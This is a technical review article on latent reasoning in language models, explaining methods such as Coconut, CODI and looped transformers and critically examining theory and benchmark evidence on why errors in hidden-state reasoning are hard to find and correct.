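# Why errors in a language model's latent reasoning are hard to locate and correct

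## What latent reasoning is and what correcting it would require

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model does in its internal vectors of numbers, without writing the intermediate steps as text. Most AI systems that handle hard problems write out much of their reasoning before the answer, so a person or another program can read the steps. Since about 2024, researchers have also built models that do some or all of the steps internally, mostly because generating text is slow and expensive.

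The drawback is that a wrong answer is harder to correct. In a written solution, someone can find the bad line, replace it and let the model continue from there. With a vector, it is much less obvious what an error would look like or what should replace it.

### Hidden states, forward passes and written steps

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Latent Space*, a survey of the field by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes the basic cycle. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which transform them and mix in information from earlier in the text. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. The model uses the final hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then picks one token and adds it to the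 text. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass and normally yields one token.

The picking step is a discretisation, which means it replaces a continuous vector with one item from a finite list. This can discard a lot of information, but the result is something people can read, unlike the vector. As Yu and colleagues point out, the individual numbers in a hidden state don't correspond in any straightforward way to anything a person would recognise.

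A model has a fixed number of layers, so a single forward pass can do only a limited number of steps in sequence. Researchers call this limit the model's depth (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Written reasoning, or chain of thought, lets a model get around this limit. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* gives the example of finding two numbers with sum 10 and product 21. The model first writes down 5 and 5, calculates that their product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7. Each written token goes back in as input, so the model can use the text as a scratch pad and continue the computation past the last layer.

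Now take a problem with three steps. A shop has 3 packs of 12 pencils, removes 8 pencils and sells the rest at 2 each. How much does it take in? The right answer is 56, because 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 8 = 28 and 28 × 2 = 56. Suppose a model answers 48. A single slip is enough to get there, and it could have happened at any of the steps:

- 3 × 12 = 32, after which 32 − 8 = 24 and 24 × 2 = 48
- 36 − 8 = 24, after which 24 × 2 = 48
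- 28 × 2 = 48

A reader can tell which step went wrong from the written chain of reasoning, but not from the answer of 48 alone. Asking again with different numbers helps a little, but only if the model makes the same mistake twice. For example, if the price were 3, an answer of 72 would suggest that the mistake came before the last step.

A written chain of reasoning shows where the text goes wrong, but the text may not match the computation that produced the answer, and Raschka notes that nothing guarantees it will. Written reasoning is therefore easier to correct than latent reasoning, but correcting it is still an unsolved problem.

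### Several steps inside one forward pass

The most ordinary form of latent reasoning needs no special model design. If a standard model is asked for only the answer to the pencil problem, any multiplying and subtracting has to happen between its layers. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey by Jindong Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), defines reasoning as producing a trace of intermediate steps and then an answer that depends on the trace. The survey calls reasoning explicit when the trace is written out as text and implicit, its word for latent, when the trace stays in hidden states.

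Models are getting better at reasoning without a written chain of thought. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability improves as a base model gets better at predicting the next token, and with some architectural changes.

Latent reasoning may not involve steps at all, though the definition suggests it does. Jindong Li and colleagues report an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2025) with models trained on arithmetic. When all the training problems followed a fixed pattern, the models answered accurately without writing out their working. When the pattern varied, they failed to generalise, and Lin and colleagues attributed the earlier success mainly to shortcuts. If a model reached 48 by a shortcut that never represented 36 or 28, there is no faulty subtraction to find and correct.

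### Fed-back vectors: Coconut and CODI

In a second form of latent reasoning, the latent steps are an explicit part of the design but still unreadable. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A marker after the question starts a latent mode, in which the model doesn't pick a token but uses its last hidden state directly as the input at the next position. A second marker ends the mode, and the model returns to text.

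A standard model has no experience of receiving its own hidden states as input, so it has to learn. Coconut starts from written solutions and takes the writing away bit by bit. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the procedure runs as follows, with the pencil problem as the illustration:

1. The model trains on complete written solutions.
2. The researchers delete the first written step and put two fed-back vectors in its place. "3 × 12 = 36" disappears, and the model has to continue from the question and two vectors to "36 − 8 = 28".
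3. They delete the second step, which makes four vectors, and then the third, which makes six. Only the answer remains as text.
4. In a last stage the number of vectors stays at six and any further written steps go too, which takes care of problems with more than three steps.

At each stage, training adjusts the model to reduce its errors on the remaining text, not on the question or the vectors. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective pushes a vector to help predict what comes later, rather than to compress the step it replaced. So nothing requires the second vector to hold the number 36, or the fourth to hold 28.

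GPT-2, a small model, solved 34.1% of the GSM8K test problems using six vectors, compared with 42.9% using written steps and 16.5% using neither. When it was trained only on the last stage, without gradually removing the written steps, it solved 14.4%. In this set-up at least, the vectors became useful only when written solutions guided the training.

CODI, which Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) presented in *CODI*, replaces the stages with a single round of training. One model learns two tasks side by side. In the teacher task it learns to produce the written solution and the answer. In the student task it sees only the question, generates six fed-back vectors (a small extra network transforms each of them on the way back in) and then gives the answer. A third term ties the two together, so that the quantity to minimise is

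$$aT + bS + cD$$

where *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that the researchers choose. *T* and *S* measure the errors in predicting text, in the teacher task and the student task respectively. *D*, the distillation term, looks at just one token, the colon in "The answer is:". It takes the hidden states at that colon in both tasks, layer by layer, and averages the absolute differences between them. The adjustment goes one way: this term pulls the student's states towards the teacher's and leaves the teacher's alone.

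Shen and colleagues drop the last written step from every solution in the training data. For the pencils, the teacher's text would include "3 × 12 = 36" and "36 − 8 = 28" but not "28 × 2 = 56". If the last step were present, the teacher could copy 56 from the text to the answer. The state at the colon would then encode copying, which wouldn't help because the student has nothing to copy from.

CODI nearly matches written reasoning on GSM8K with GPT-2 (43.7% against 44.1%) but falls further behind with a one-billion-parameter Llama model (55.6% against 61.6%). Its individual latent vectors get little guidance from the written solution, because training aligns the model's hidden states in the two modes only at the colon before the answer. Shen and colleagues note that the vectors have no exact targets to imitate, and they credit this for CODI's tendency to memorise less. This may well help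 accuracy, but it also means there is no correct version of a given vector to compare it with when looking for errors.

Coconut adds a further complication because one vector can apparently carry several candidate steps at once. Hao and colleagues tested this on logic puzzles in which the model has to find a path through a web of invented categories. They forced the model back into text after the first vector and looked at which category it would name next. In their worked example, "lempus" was the most probable, at 0.33. After the second vector, the most probable was "rorpus", at 0.87, which lies on a branch that does not go through "lempus". It is hard to say whether the first vector was wrong, because its leading candidate did not prevail but the eventual path was still available. If the model had written "lempus" as its first step, it would have been committed to that branch.

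### Recurrent depth

The third form adds computation inside the production of each token. A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, runs the same layers several times before it outputs anything. Raschka describes a simple case, the open model Nanbeige4.2-3B, whose 22 layers run twice and so do the work of 44. (Press reports, which OpenAI had not confirmed when he wrote, say that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth too.)

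Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, took the idea much further with a model of 3.5 billion parameters. It has three parts. Two layers, the prelude *P*, turn the input text *x* into vectors *e*. A core block *R* of four layers then runs over and over, and two final layers, the coda *C*, turn the result into probabilities *p* for the next token:

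$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e,\, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The starting state $s_0$ is random noise. The block receives *e* again in every loop, which keeps the process stable and helps it converge to the same state whatever the initial noise. In training, the number of loops *r* varies randomly around an average of about 32, so that the model learns to work with different amounts of computation. At 32 loops, the model's eight distinct layers give an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

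More loops improved the model's accuracy on GSM8K. With eight worked examples in the prompt, it solved none of the problems with one loop and between 35% and 42% with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the answers were scored. The model also wrote out its reasoning, so this result reflects the loops and the written steps together. A model with recurrent depth can still produce a readable chain of reasoning, but it does more computation between one readable token and the next.

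*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a practical difference between the two designs. Each fed-back vector makes the sequence longer, as a written token would, while extra loops leave its length unchanged. The latent steps also differ in kind. Coconut's six vectors started out as replacements for three written steps, but the thirty-two loops over the pencil problem never corresponded to written steps. They repeatedly refine one set of states, starting from noise, so an early state is supposed to be unfinished. It would be odd to call loop 5 mistaken because it does not yet contain 28. An error here might be a state that gradually settles on the wrong result, in which case it could not be traced to a single loop.

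Geiping and colleagues also tried a rule for stopping early. The model compares its next-token probabilities after each loop with those from the loop before, and stops once the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, falls below 0.0005. A small divergence is a useful sign that the prediction has stopped changing, but it doesn't show that the prediction is correct, so a model that had settled firmly on 48 would also stop.

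### Four tasks that "correction" covers

People use "correcting" loosely for several jobs, and success at one of them implies little about the others.

Correcting an error first requires detecting that something has failed. This is trivial with an answer key, but a model in use doesn't have one, so detection means finding signs of an error in the answer, in the hidden states, or in how the two change when the question changes.

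Localising an error means identifying the first wrong step. In the pencil example, this means determining whether the model reached 24 by multiplying incorrectly (3 × 12 = 32) or by subtracting incorrectly (36 − 8 = 24). If it calculated 32 pencils in the packs, then 24 is wrong even though the subtraction is correct, and the multiplication is the step that needs correcting.

Correcting an error means changing the faulty step so that the rest of the computation reaches the right answer. In text, one can replace a wrong 24 with the correct 28, delete everything after it and let the model continue. Zirui Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* that this kind of editing does not carry over directly to latent reasoning, because latent steps are not discrete items that a person can edit, and the relevant information is often spread over many components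 of a vector and over several steps.

Whoever runs the model can overwrite any fed-back vector $h_t$ with a new one, $\tilde{h}_t$, and let the later steps continue from it. This operation is written $do(h_t \leftarrow \tilde{h}_t)$. The hard part is choosing $\tilde{h}_t$. In Geiping and colleagues' model, a hidden state consists of 5,280 numbers, and there is no table for looking up the values that mean "28 pencils left" in a particular problem. One could copy them from a correct run, but anyone who has such a run already has the answer.

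The last task is to check that the correction worked for the right reason. Suppose someone overwrites the sixth vector and the model now answers 56. The change may have fixed the subtraction, or the new vector may just make "56" more likely, whatever the question. Changing the price to 3 after the repair would distinguish the two, because only a working calculation would give 84. Few evaluations include this kind of check. Jindong Li and colleagues complain that researchers judge latent reasoning almost exclusively by final answers, which makes it hard to diagnose failures or to tell reasoning from shallow shortcuts.

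### The claim under examination

In the same survey, Jindong Li and colleagues write that latent reasoning has "no built-in mechanisms for guiding, inspecting, or correcting the internal reasoning process", a claim that the evidence below tests. They add that latent reasoning often fails silently, with no intermediate signal or estimate of uncertainty, and that the resulting brittle behaviour makes these models less reliable when the stakes are high.

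The first of these claims is about design, and for models like Coconut it is true almost by definition, because the method removes the written steps that people would inspect. It leaves open whether tools added from outside could inspect the reasoning. The second claim is empirical, and the survey offers little evidence for it. The survey cites Kudo et al. (2024), but by its own summary that study examined whether a model settles its answer before or during its written chain, not how often failures go unsignalled. For the related point that models can skip or fuse critical steps without warning, it cites Liu et al. (2024), which it earlier summarises as showing that models can learn to skip some steps with no loss of accuracy. A skipped step is therefore not necessarily a failure. The second claim is plausible, but it needs better evidence than the survey gives.

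Jindong Li and colleagues then call for several remedies. These are proposals rather than results, because the survey introduces no models of its own.

*Adjustable reasoning budgets* would let a user give a model more or less latent computation. In recurrent-depth models, this can already be done by changing the number of loops. It is not yet known whether extra loops correct an error or only reinforce it.

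*Confidence-aware execution* would have the model take its own uncertainty into account as it reasons, which mainly concerns detecting errors. The stopping rule above is similar but cruder, and it has the weakness already noted.

*Reversible computation* would make it possible to return to an earlier point, though the survey does not explain how. For fed-back vectors, saving a copy of each one would be enough if someone knew how far back to go.

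Finally, they suggest partial intervention, by *steering hidden states* or *verifying the transitions* from one to the next. Steering is an attempt to correct errors. Verification would help locate them, but it needs a standard for a correct transition. Neither Coconut's training nor CODI's provides one, so it would have to come from elsewhere, such as a second model or a probe (a small classifier that reads a given quantity out of hidden states).

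## Theory: how an error grows from one hidden step to the next

Once a model has written "28", its next step starts from exactly 28, however unsure the model was when it picked the number. If the model instead passes a vector to the next step, nothing rounds the vector off, so a small error in it carries over. That error might then shrink, stay about the same or grow.

In *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) argue mathematically that written reasoning removes small errors at every word, while latent reasoning lets them build up. They use this to explain why Coconut does worse than written reasoning at arithmetic. Their claim about written reasoning mostly holds up, but the one about latent reasoning is much weaker than its formula makes it look.

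### What choosing a word discards

Before a model picks a token, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. If one token's logit is higher than another's by Δ, that token is $e^{\Delta}$ times as probable. Suppose that at the subtraction step of the pencil problem, "28" has a logit of 6 and the runner-up, "24", has 4. If noise changes these logits to 5.7 and 4.5, "28" becomes less probable relative to "24", but it is still the top choice, and the next forward pass receives the same "28" as it would have without the noise.

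Zou and colleagues call this kind of noise a sub-decisional perturbation. Formally, it is a change ε to the logits *l* that leaves the top-scoring token the same:

$$\operatorname{argmax}(l + \varepsilon) = \operatorname{argmax}(l)$$

The decision margin is the gap between the two highest logits (2 in the example, and 1.2 after the noise). Zou and colleagues prove that if the noise at every step is sub-decisional, the written solution is the same as it would have been without noise. The proof goes word by word. The noise leaves the first word unchanged, so the second pass starts from the same text, and the same argument applies to each later word.

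They also define a Symbolic Index, *I*, which is the probability of the most likely token at a given step. All the other tokens share the remaining 1 − *I*, so the runner-up can't have more than that, and it follows that

$$\Delta \ge \log\frac{I}{1-I}$$

An index of 0.99 guarantees a margin of at least 4.6, while an index of 0.6 guarantees only 0.4. A confident model can therefore tolerate more noise before it writes a different word.

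Discretisation also corrects errors outside language. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes transformers that predict the next points of a trajectory through space. Errors accumulate considerably faster when the model outputs continuous coordinates than when it picks from a finite list, because picking replaces a slightly wrong prediction with a value on the list. Moderate noise in the training data reduced this accumulation for continuous prediction. For latent reasoning, *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) proposes discrete latent tokens as anchors. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) corrupts a model's discrete states during training so that the model learns to repair them.

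### The compounding formula

For latent reasoning, Zou and colleagues treat each step as a function *f* that turns one vector into the next, with a little random noise added every time. They then compare the noisy run with a run of the same model without noise. What happens to the distance between the two depends on the Lipschitz constant *L* of *f*, the smallest number for which

$$\lVert f(a) - f(b) \rVert \le L\, \lVert a - b \rVert$$

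holds for any two states *a* and *b*. If *L* is 0.9, a step always brings two states at least 10% closer together. If *L* is 1.1, it can push them up to 10% further apart.

Let a vector have *d* components and let the noise in each have variance σ². Every step then adds *d*σ² to the average squared distance, and it multiplies whatever was already there by at most *L*². After *M* steps the newest noise counts once, the noise from the step before counts *L*² times, the noise before that *L*⁴ times, and the sum is

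$$d\sigma^2\left(1 + L^2 + L^4 + \dots + L^{2(M-1)}\right) = d\sigma^2\,\frac{1-L^{2M}}{1-L^2}$$

(For *L* = 1 it is simply *Md*σ².) In units of *d*σ², the noise from a single step, this gives:

| *L* | 1 step | 6 steps | 20 steps | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 20 | none |
| 1.1 | 1 | 10 | 211 | none |

Coconut and CODI use six latent steps on GSM8K, and over six steps the difference between *L* = 0.9 and *L* = 1.1 is noticeable but not dramatic. The error values are squared distances, so a value of 10 means that the typical distance is about three times what it was after one step. The error explodes only over more steps, and only if *L* is above 1.

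Zou and colleagues write that error "still accumulates" when *L* is 1 or less. This is misleading for values below 1, because the error levels off. At *L* = 0.9, it has almost reached its limit by step 20.

### How much the formula proves

The theorem presents the formula as an equality, but the proof in the appendix derives an upper bound. The squared error equals this bound only in special cases, such as when a step stretches every deviation by exactly *L*. In general, it follows only that the squared error lies between *d*σ² (the last step's own noise) and the value of the formula.

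That range can be very wide. The version of GPT-2 in these experiments has 768 numbers in each hidden state. If a step stretches deviations by a factor of 1.1 in one direction and halves them in the other 767, its *L* is 1.1, because *L* reflects the worst direction. After 20 steps, the formula gives 211, while the true value is about 1.6. But 1.6 is an average over all directions, so the error in the number of pencils could still be large if the stretched direction encodes it.

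The right value of *L* for a real model is also unclear. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention, the operation by which transformers mix information between positions, has no finite *L* that covers all possible inputs. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that bounds exist for inputs of limited size, but that they grow with input size and sequence length. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) measured local values of *L* in GPT-2 and in BERT, an older language model, and found that on ordinary text they grew roughly with the fourth root of the number of tokens. Coconut's sequence gets longer with every latent step, so even a local *L* would not stay fixed.

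Zou and colleagues also assume that each vector depends only on the one before it, whereas Coconut can attend to the question and all its earlier vectors. An early error can therefore affect the answer in more ways, but the model can also use the original question, which the error has not changed, to recover.

### Random noise and actual mistakes

A bigger problem is that the formula measures the distance from the model's own noise-free run, which may be wrong. Suppose a model has learned to treat "removes 8 pencils" as "removes 12 pencils". It then always calculates 36 − 12 = 24 and 24 × 2 = 48. Without noise, the formula gives an error of zero even though the answer is wrong.

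Systematic errors also accumulate more than independent random errors, which partly cancel out. If each step multiplies every deviation by 0.9, replacing the random noise with a constant push of the same squared size raises the squared error after six steps from 3.8 to about 22, and its ceiling from 5.3 to 100. The formula can therefore greatly underestimate the effect of a consistent mistake, even though it is a worst case for random noise.

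The guarantee for written reasoning has a different weakness, which is that it holds by construction. It assumes that the noise never changes a word. Noise from a normal distribution has no maximum size, so now and then it will exceed any margin. If it changed one word in a thousand, a solution of 25 words would have about a 2.5% chance of containing a changed word, and a solution of 200 words about 18%. Once the model has written "24", every later pass reads 24 as cleanly as it would have read 28. Choosing words removes many small errors at the cost of an occasional large one, which then persists. (At least it persists where someone can see it.)

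The theorem also assumes that the model always picks the top-scoring token, but models often sample and sometimes pick a less likely one. And it assumes that the noise enters at the very end of the forward pass. Later passes use hidden states from earlier positions as well as the written words, so noise that entered before the end of a pass could still reach later passes despite the reset.

Zou and colleagues tested the theory on 330 GSM8K problems. As they increased the noise, the accuracy of written reasoning stayed flat up to a threshold and then dropped sharply, while Coconut's accuracy fell from the start. In written reasoning, they added the noise to the last hidden state just before the model picked a token, so the choice of token could discard it. In Coconut, they added it to every latent vector, which went straight into the next step. The result confirms that the reset exists, but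 because the noise was added in different places, it isn't a fair comparison of how robust the two methods are. A better way to measure compounding would be to add noise at a single step and vary how many steps come after it.

They also interpret Coconut's immediate decline as a sign that its decision margin is close to zero. This interpretation doesn't fit their formula for the share of accuracy that survives, $\Phi(\Delta/(\sqrt{C}\,\sigma))$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *C* is a constant. With a margin of exactly zero, the formula gives one half at every noise level. A gradual decline looks more like the result of a mixture of problems with different positive margins.

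A model that reasons about images provides more direct evidence that errors accumulate. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, to compare the model's latent vectors with the correct ones. The seventh vector had a similarity of 0.430 when the model generated all its vectors itself, and 0.478 when the researchers supplied the correct vectors for the first six steps. So errors do accumulate, but accumulation is a small part of the problem in this model. The seventh vector was far off even when the previous six were correct, and the first had a similarity of only 0.484.

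CODI's results don't fit the theory well either. Like Coconut, CODI doesn't choose a word between one vector and the next, yet with GPT-2 it scores nearly as well on GSM8K as written reasoning does. If the lack of this reset were the main reason for Coconut's weak arithmetic, CODI should be weak at arithmetic too.

### Keeping several paths open

The same lack of commitment can help when the task is to find a path, as in the puzzle with invented categories, because Coconut's vectors can represent several candidates at once. But in arithmetic only one number is right, and a vector that represents both 28 and 24 as candidates is of little use in the multiplication that follows.

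Zou and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They take a decision with *B* valid options and define an ideal explorer as one that gives each option the same probability. They then measure how far the model's probabilities are from that ideal, using the KL divergence *D*. Their appendix proves that

$$D \ge -\log B - \frac{1}{B}\left[\log I + (B-1)\log\frac{1-I}{B-1}\right]$$

With four options, the bound is 0 at an index of 0.25, about 0.25 at an index of 0.6 and 2.9 at 0.99. (The inequality printed in the theorem itself is a different one, and it fails in some cases, for example with 100 options and an index of 0.5 when the other options are equally likely.)

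The result is correct, but it nearly follows from the definitions. If exploring means spreading probability evenly, a confident model necessarily explores less. The theorem doesn't show that an even spread finds more solutions, and when a model can already identify the right branch, taking it is best. The theorem also applies to one decision at a time, so a model could spread probability across several branches at one step and concentrate it on one at the next. Zou and colleagues recommend building models that do this.

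Coconut may already do this to some extent. Zou and colleagues report that its index stays below 0.6 on the category puzzles and between 0.2 and 0.5 on GSM8K, but each result comes from a plot of a single problem. In the example from Hao and colleagues, the model assigned its leading category a much higher probability after the second vector than after the first, which looks like exploring first and committing later.

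A low index can also occur with a large margin. When the index is below 0.5, as the GSM8K values are, the bound on the margin is negative and therefore uninformative. For example, with an index of 0.4, the margin is 0.03 if the runner-up has a probability of 0.39. If the remaining probability is instead split among sixty tokens at 0.01 each, the margin is 3.7, which is quite safe.

Zou and colleagues also present a theorem on Coconut's staged training. They conclude that training without the stages must fall short because the model learns from its own poor latent states. Their proof constructs an example in which all the training states are useless shortcuts. This shows that training can fail this way, but not that it must. CODI trains in a single round and works, though it also relies on written solutions.

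### What convergence repairs

We can also analyze latent steps by where they end up. Dynamical systems theory studies processes that apply the same rule repeatedly, which describes a looped transformer well. A state that the rule leaves unchanged is a fixed point. If nearby states move towards it, the fixed point is an attractor, and the set of starting states that end up there is its basin.

If a disturbance moves the state but leaves it in the same basin, later loops bring it back. Choosing a word is somewhat similar, since many slightly different states produce the same word. The drawback is also the same, because a state that crosses into another basin won't return by itself, just as a wrong word won't correct itself.

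Convergence doesn't require *L* to be below 1. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, illustrates this with a rule for two numbers, which multiplies a deviation by the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

A deviation of 1 in the second number grows to about 5 after one step and 19 after ten, then shrinks to 1.4 after 50 steps and less than 0.02 after 100. The most that a single step can multiply a deviation by is just over 5, which is this rule's *L*. The long-run rate, called the spectral radius, is 0.9. Whether the long-run rate is useful depends on when the model stops, since a run of six steps with this rule would end while the deviation was still growing.

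Buehlmaier found the same pattern in small looped transformers with random weights. In one setting, the worst one-step growth averaged 1.88 and the long-run rate averaged 0.84 among the models that settled. One of the ten models had not settled after 20,000 loops.

Larger models often settle too. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped language models on 256 GSM8K problems. Three quickly approached fixed points: Geiping and colleagues' model, Parcae, and a Llama model converted to loops. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. Blayney and colleagues report spectral radii between 0.24 and 0.52 for Geiping and colleagues' model and three converted models, but they note that this analysis doesn't strictly apply to the former. The radii also describe only the linear part of the update, and the rate for the full update may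 be much closer to 1. In Buehlmaier's setting above, the linear part alone had a rate of 0.3.

Too much convergence also causes problems, because it shrinks every difference, including the difference between 36 pencils and 32. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) analyzes this for a model that receives the question only as its starting state. If the long-run rate is below 1, the influence of the starting state, and therefore of the question, fades exponentially. Geiping and colleagues avoid this by feeding the input in again at every loop.

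### Settling on a wrong answer

An attractor is not mathematically guaranteed to be correct. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term *spurious fixed point* for a stable state that decodes to a wrong solution, and notes that extra computation helps only if the dynamics correct errors instead of stabilising them.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found such points in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small recurrent network that solves Sudoku puzzles. In one puzzle they mapped two competing attractors, one right and one wrong. The model reached the solution within one or two steps when they started it closer to the right attractor, but got stuck for many steps or permanently when they started it closer to the wrong one. The wrong state was a plausible near-solution with few rule violations, and on the straight line from there to the true solution,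 the violations increased slightly before falling to zero. Ren and Liu suggest, only as a hypothesis, that the model implicitly reduces violations. If so, it would have to increase them first to get from the wrong state to the solution.

A correct answer can also be unstable. On very easy puzzles, such as those with a single row missing, the same model kept the solution only about 75% of the time. Buehlmaier trained a small model to copy a symbol across several positions in eight loops, and it answered correctly only when run for about eight loops. When it ran on to its fixed point, it lost the answer, even though the fixed point was more stable than before training.

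In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) show how a model can learn to escape wrong answers. They trained a small looped transformer on systems of eight equations with eight unknowns. Each unknown could be 0, 1 or 2, giving 6,561 candidate solutions. Early in training, the model converged smoothly to a nearby fixed point, which was usually wrong, and every small disturbance died out. After about 150,000 training steps, accuracy rose abruptly. The wrong fixed points had turned into saddles, which attract states from some directions but push them away along others, so the model could now leave them and reach the true solution.

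This suggests that growing deviations can sometimes be useful. The early model was stable in the sense that scores well under Zou and colleagues' formula, but it was mostly wrong. The later model needed some unstable directions to correct itself. These directions appeared only for the unknowns that required several steps of elimination, not for those that direct substitution could solve.

Instability can slow a model down. In trained models for Sudoku, mazes and other puzzles, Lai and colleagues found that a tiny change in the starting state could increase the time to a solution by orders of magnitude. The slow runs spent a long time near answers that were almost right, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a dead end in a maze. Someone who decoded one of these states mid-run would see a mistake, but the model might be about to correct it.

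### Measuring CODI and Coconut

Sudoku solvers are a long way from language models. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, applied similar ideas to CODI and Coconut in a study from July 2026. They used GPT-2 versions of both and recorded the six latent vectors for 8,792 problems, the training and test sets of GSM8K combined. Their main measure of stability compares the length of one move with the length of the move before:

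$$\lambda(t) = \log\frac{\lVert z_{t+1}-z_t\rVert}{\lVert z_t-z_{t-1}\rVert}$$

Here $z_t$ is the vector at step *t*, and a negative value means the moves are getting shorter. The value was negative throughout for CODI but had a sharp positive peak at step 3 for Coconut. Duraipandian and colleagues describe CODI as a stable attractor and Coconut as an unstable, expanding system that explores several paths.

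The data don't fully support these labels. λ is meant as a surrogate for Lyapunov sensitivity, the rate at which two nearby runs separate, but it is calculated from only one run. It shows whether that run is slowing down, but little about what would happen to an error. Coconut's move from the second vector to the third was unusually short, which could explain its peak in λ, because a move of ordinary length after a short one is enough to make λ positive. Six steps are also very few for judging where a process finally settles.

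Duraipandian and colleagues acknowledge that shorter moves don't mean the answer is right. CODI's moves get steadily shorter, but with GPT-2 it still gets more than half of the GSM8K test problems wrong. When they projected the vectors onto the two directions of greatest variation, the average paths for right and wrong answers nearly overlapped in Coconut, and the projections mostly reflected which step a vector came from. In their discussion, they link shorter paths to correct answers in CODI, but in their appendix they report slightly longer paths for correct answers in both models.

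They got a more promising result when they added random noise to the input and measured how far the latent vectors moved. They used versions of CODI and Coconut with extra training that ties each vector to a written step. At the two lower noise levels, the vectors moved further on average when the model's answer was wrong than when it was right. Measuring this movement doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it could help detect errors, but it wouldn't identify the step where the error began.

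## Behavioural tests: silent failures, and how well errors are found in written reasoning

Most people who use a language model see only a question and an answer, sometimes with text in between, and can't measure how far the model's hidden vectors move. From what they see, they can estimate how often a latent reasoner is wrong, but they can tell much less about where an error began.

### How often latent reasoners are wrong

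In the first results for Coconut, it scored about nine points lower than written reasoning on GSM8K, a gap that Zou and colleagues attribute to noise building up between vectors. But on ProsQA, Hao and colleagues' puzzles about invented categories, Coconut scored 97.0% and written reasoning scored 77.5%.

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and at first the arithmetic gap grew as researchers moved to larger models. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, compared methods that had all learned from the same 385,000 training problems. Their results on GSM8K were:

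| Model | Answer only | Written steps | CODI | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1% | 42.7% | 42.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 28.8% | 58.4% | 52.7% | 57.3% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 38.3% | 71.5% | 60.8% | 70.0% |

CODI falls further behind written reasoning as model size increases, and at three billion parameters it trails by almost eleven points. Fan and colleagues' LOTUS stays within a point and a half. It places six blocks of blank positions between the question and the answer, runs the model over all of them at once, and repeats this six times. Each block is trained to predict the words of one written step, so its positions get exact targets that CODI's vectors lack. LOTUS also nearly matched written reasoning when the written solutions used full sentences instead of bare equations (68.1% against 68.4%).

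Other recent methods also come close to the accuracy of written reasoning. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports reaching 97% of that accuracy at 3.9 times the speed, compared with 94% at twice the speed for CODI in the same test.

On harder problems, the result depends on the training. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) compares the two kinds of reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on three sets of competition mathematics and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After supervised training, written reasoning was ahead, with an average of 29.9% against 27.0%. After reinforcement learning, latent reasoning led by 41.7% to 37.5%, and it was less than a third as long. (On GPQA alone, written reasoning kept a small lead.)

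A token limit can bias such comparisons against written reasoning. In *Rethinking LLM Reasoning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a small network that produces all the latent vectors in a single pass. With a limit of 512 tokens, their method averaged 44.9% on five benchmarks, against 37.9% for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model's written reasoning. With 1,024 tokens, the lead shrank to less than one percentage point. A related model wrote about 3,500 tokens per problem without a limit, so the 512-token limit probably cut many written solutions short.

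Latent reasoning therefore no longer has a general accuracy gap. On school mathematics, the gap has nearly closed for models of up to three billion parameters. The result could differ for the leading commercial models, which are far larger.

Making latent reasoning about as accurate as written reasoning doesn't make the remaining errors easier to correct. The larger Llama model gets roughly 30% of GSM8K problems wrong with either written steps or LOTUS, and LOTUS leaves no written solution to check.

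### What a wrong answer gives away

We can sometimes infer a model's mistake from its wrong answer. If a model answers 72 to the pencil problem, it probably skipped the subtraction, since 36 × 2 = 72. But if it combines the subtraction and the multiplication into one operation and still gets 56, we can't tell from the answer. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that such skipping can also be harmless.

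Shortcuts like those Lin and colleagues (2025) saw in arithmetic are easier to expose because they fail when the pattern changes. Suppose every training problem mentions the packs first, then the removal and then the price. A model could learn to combine the numbers by their position in the text, and it would go wrong when a problem mentioned the price first. Changing the order would show when the model fails, but it wouldn't point to a faulty step.

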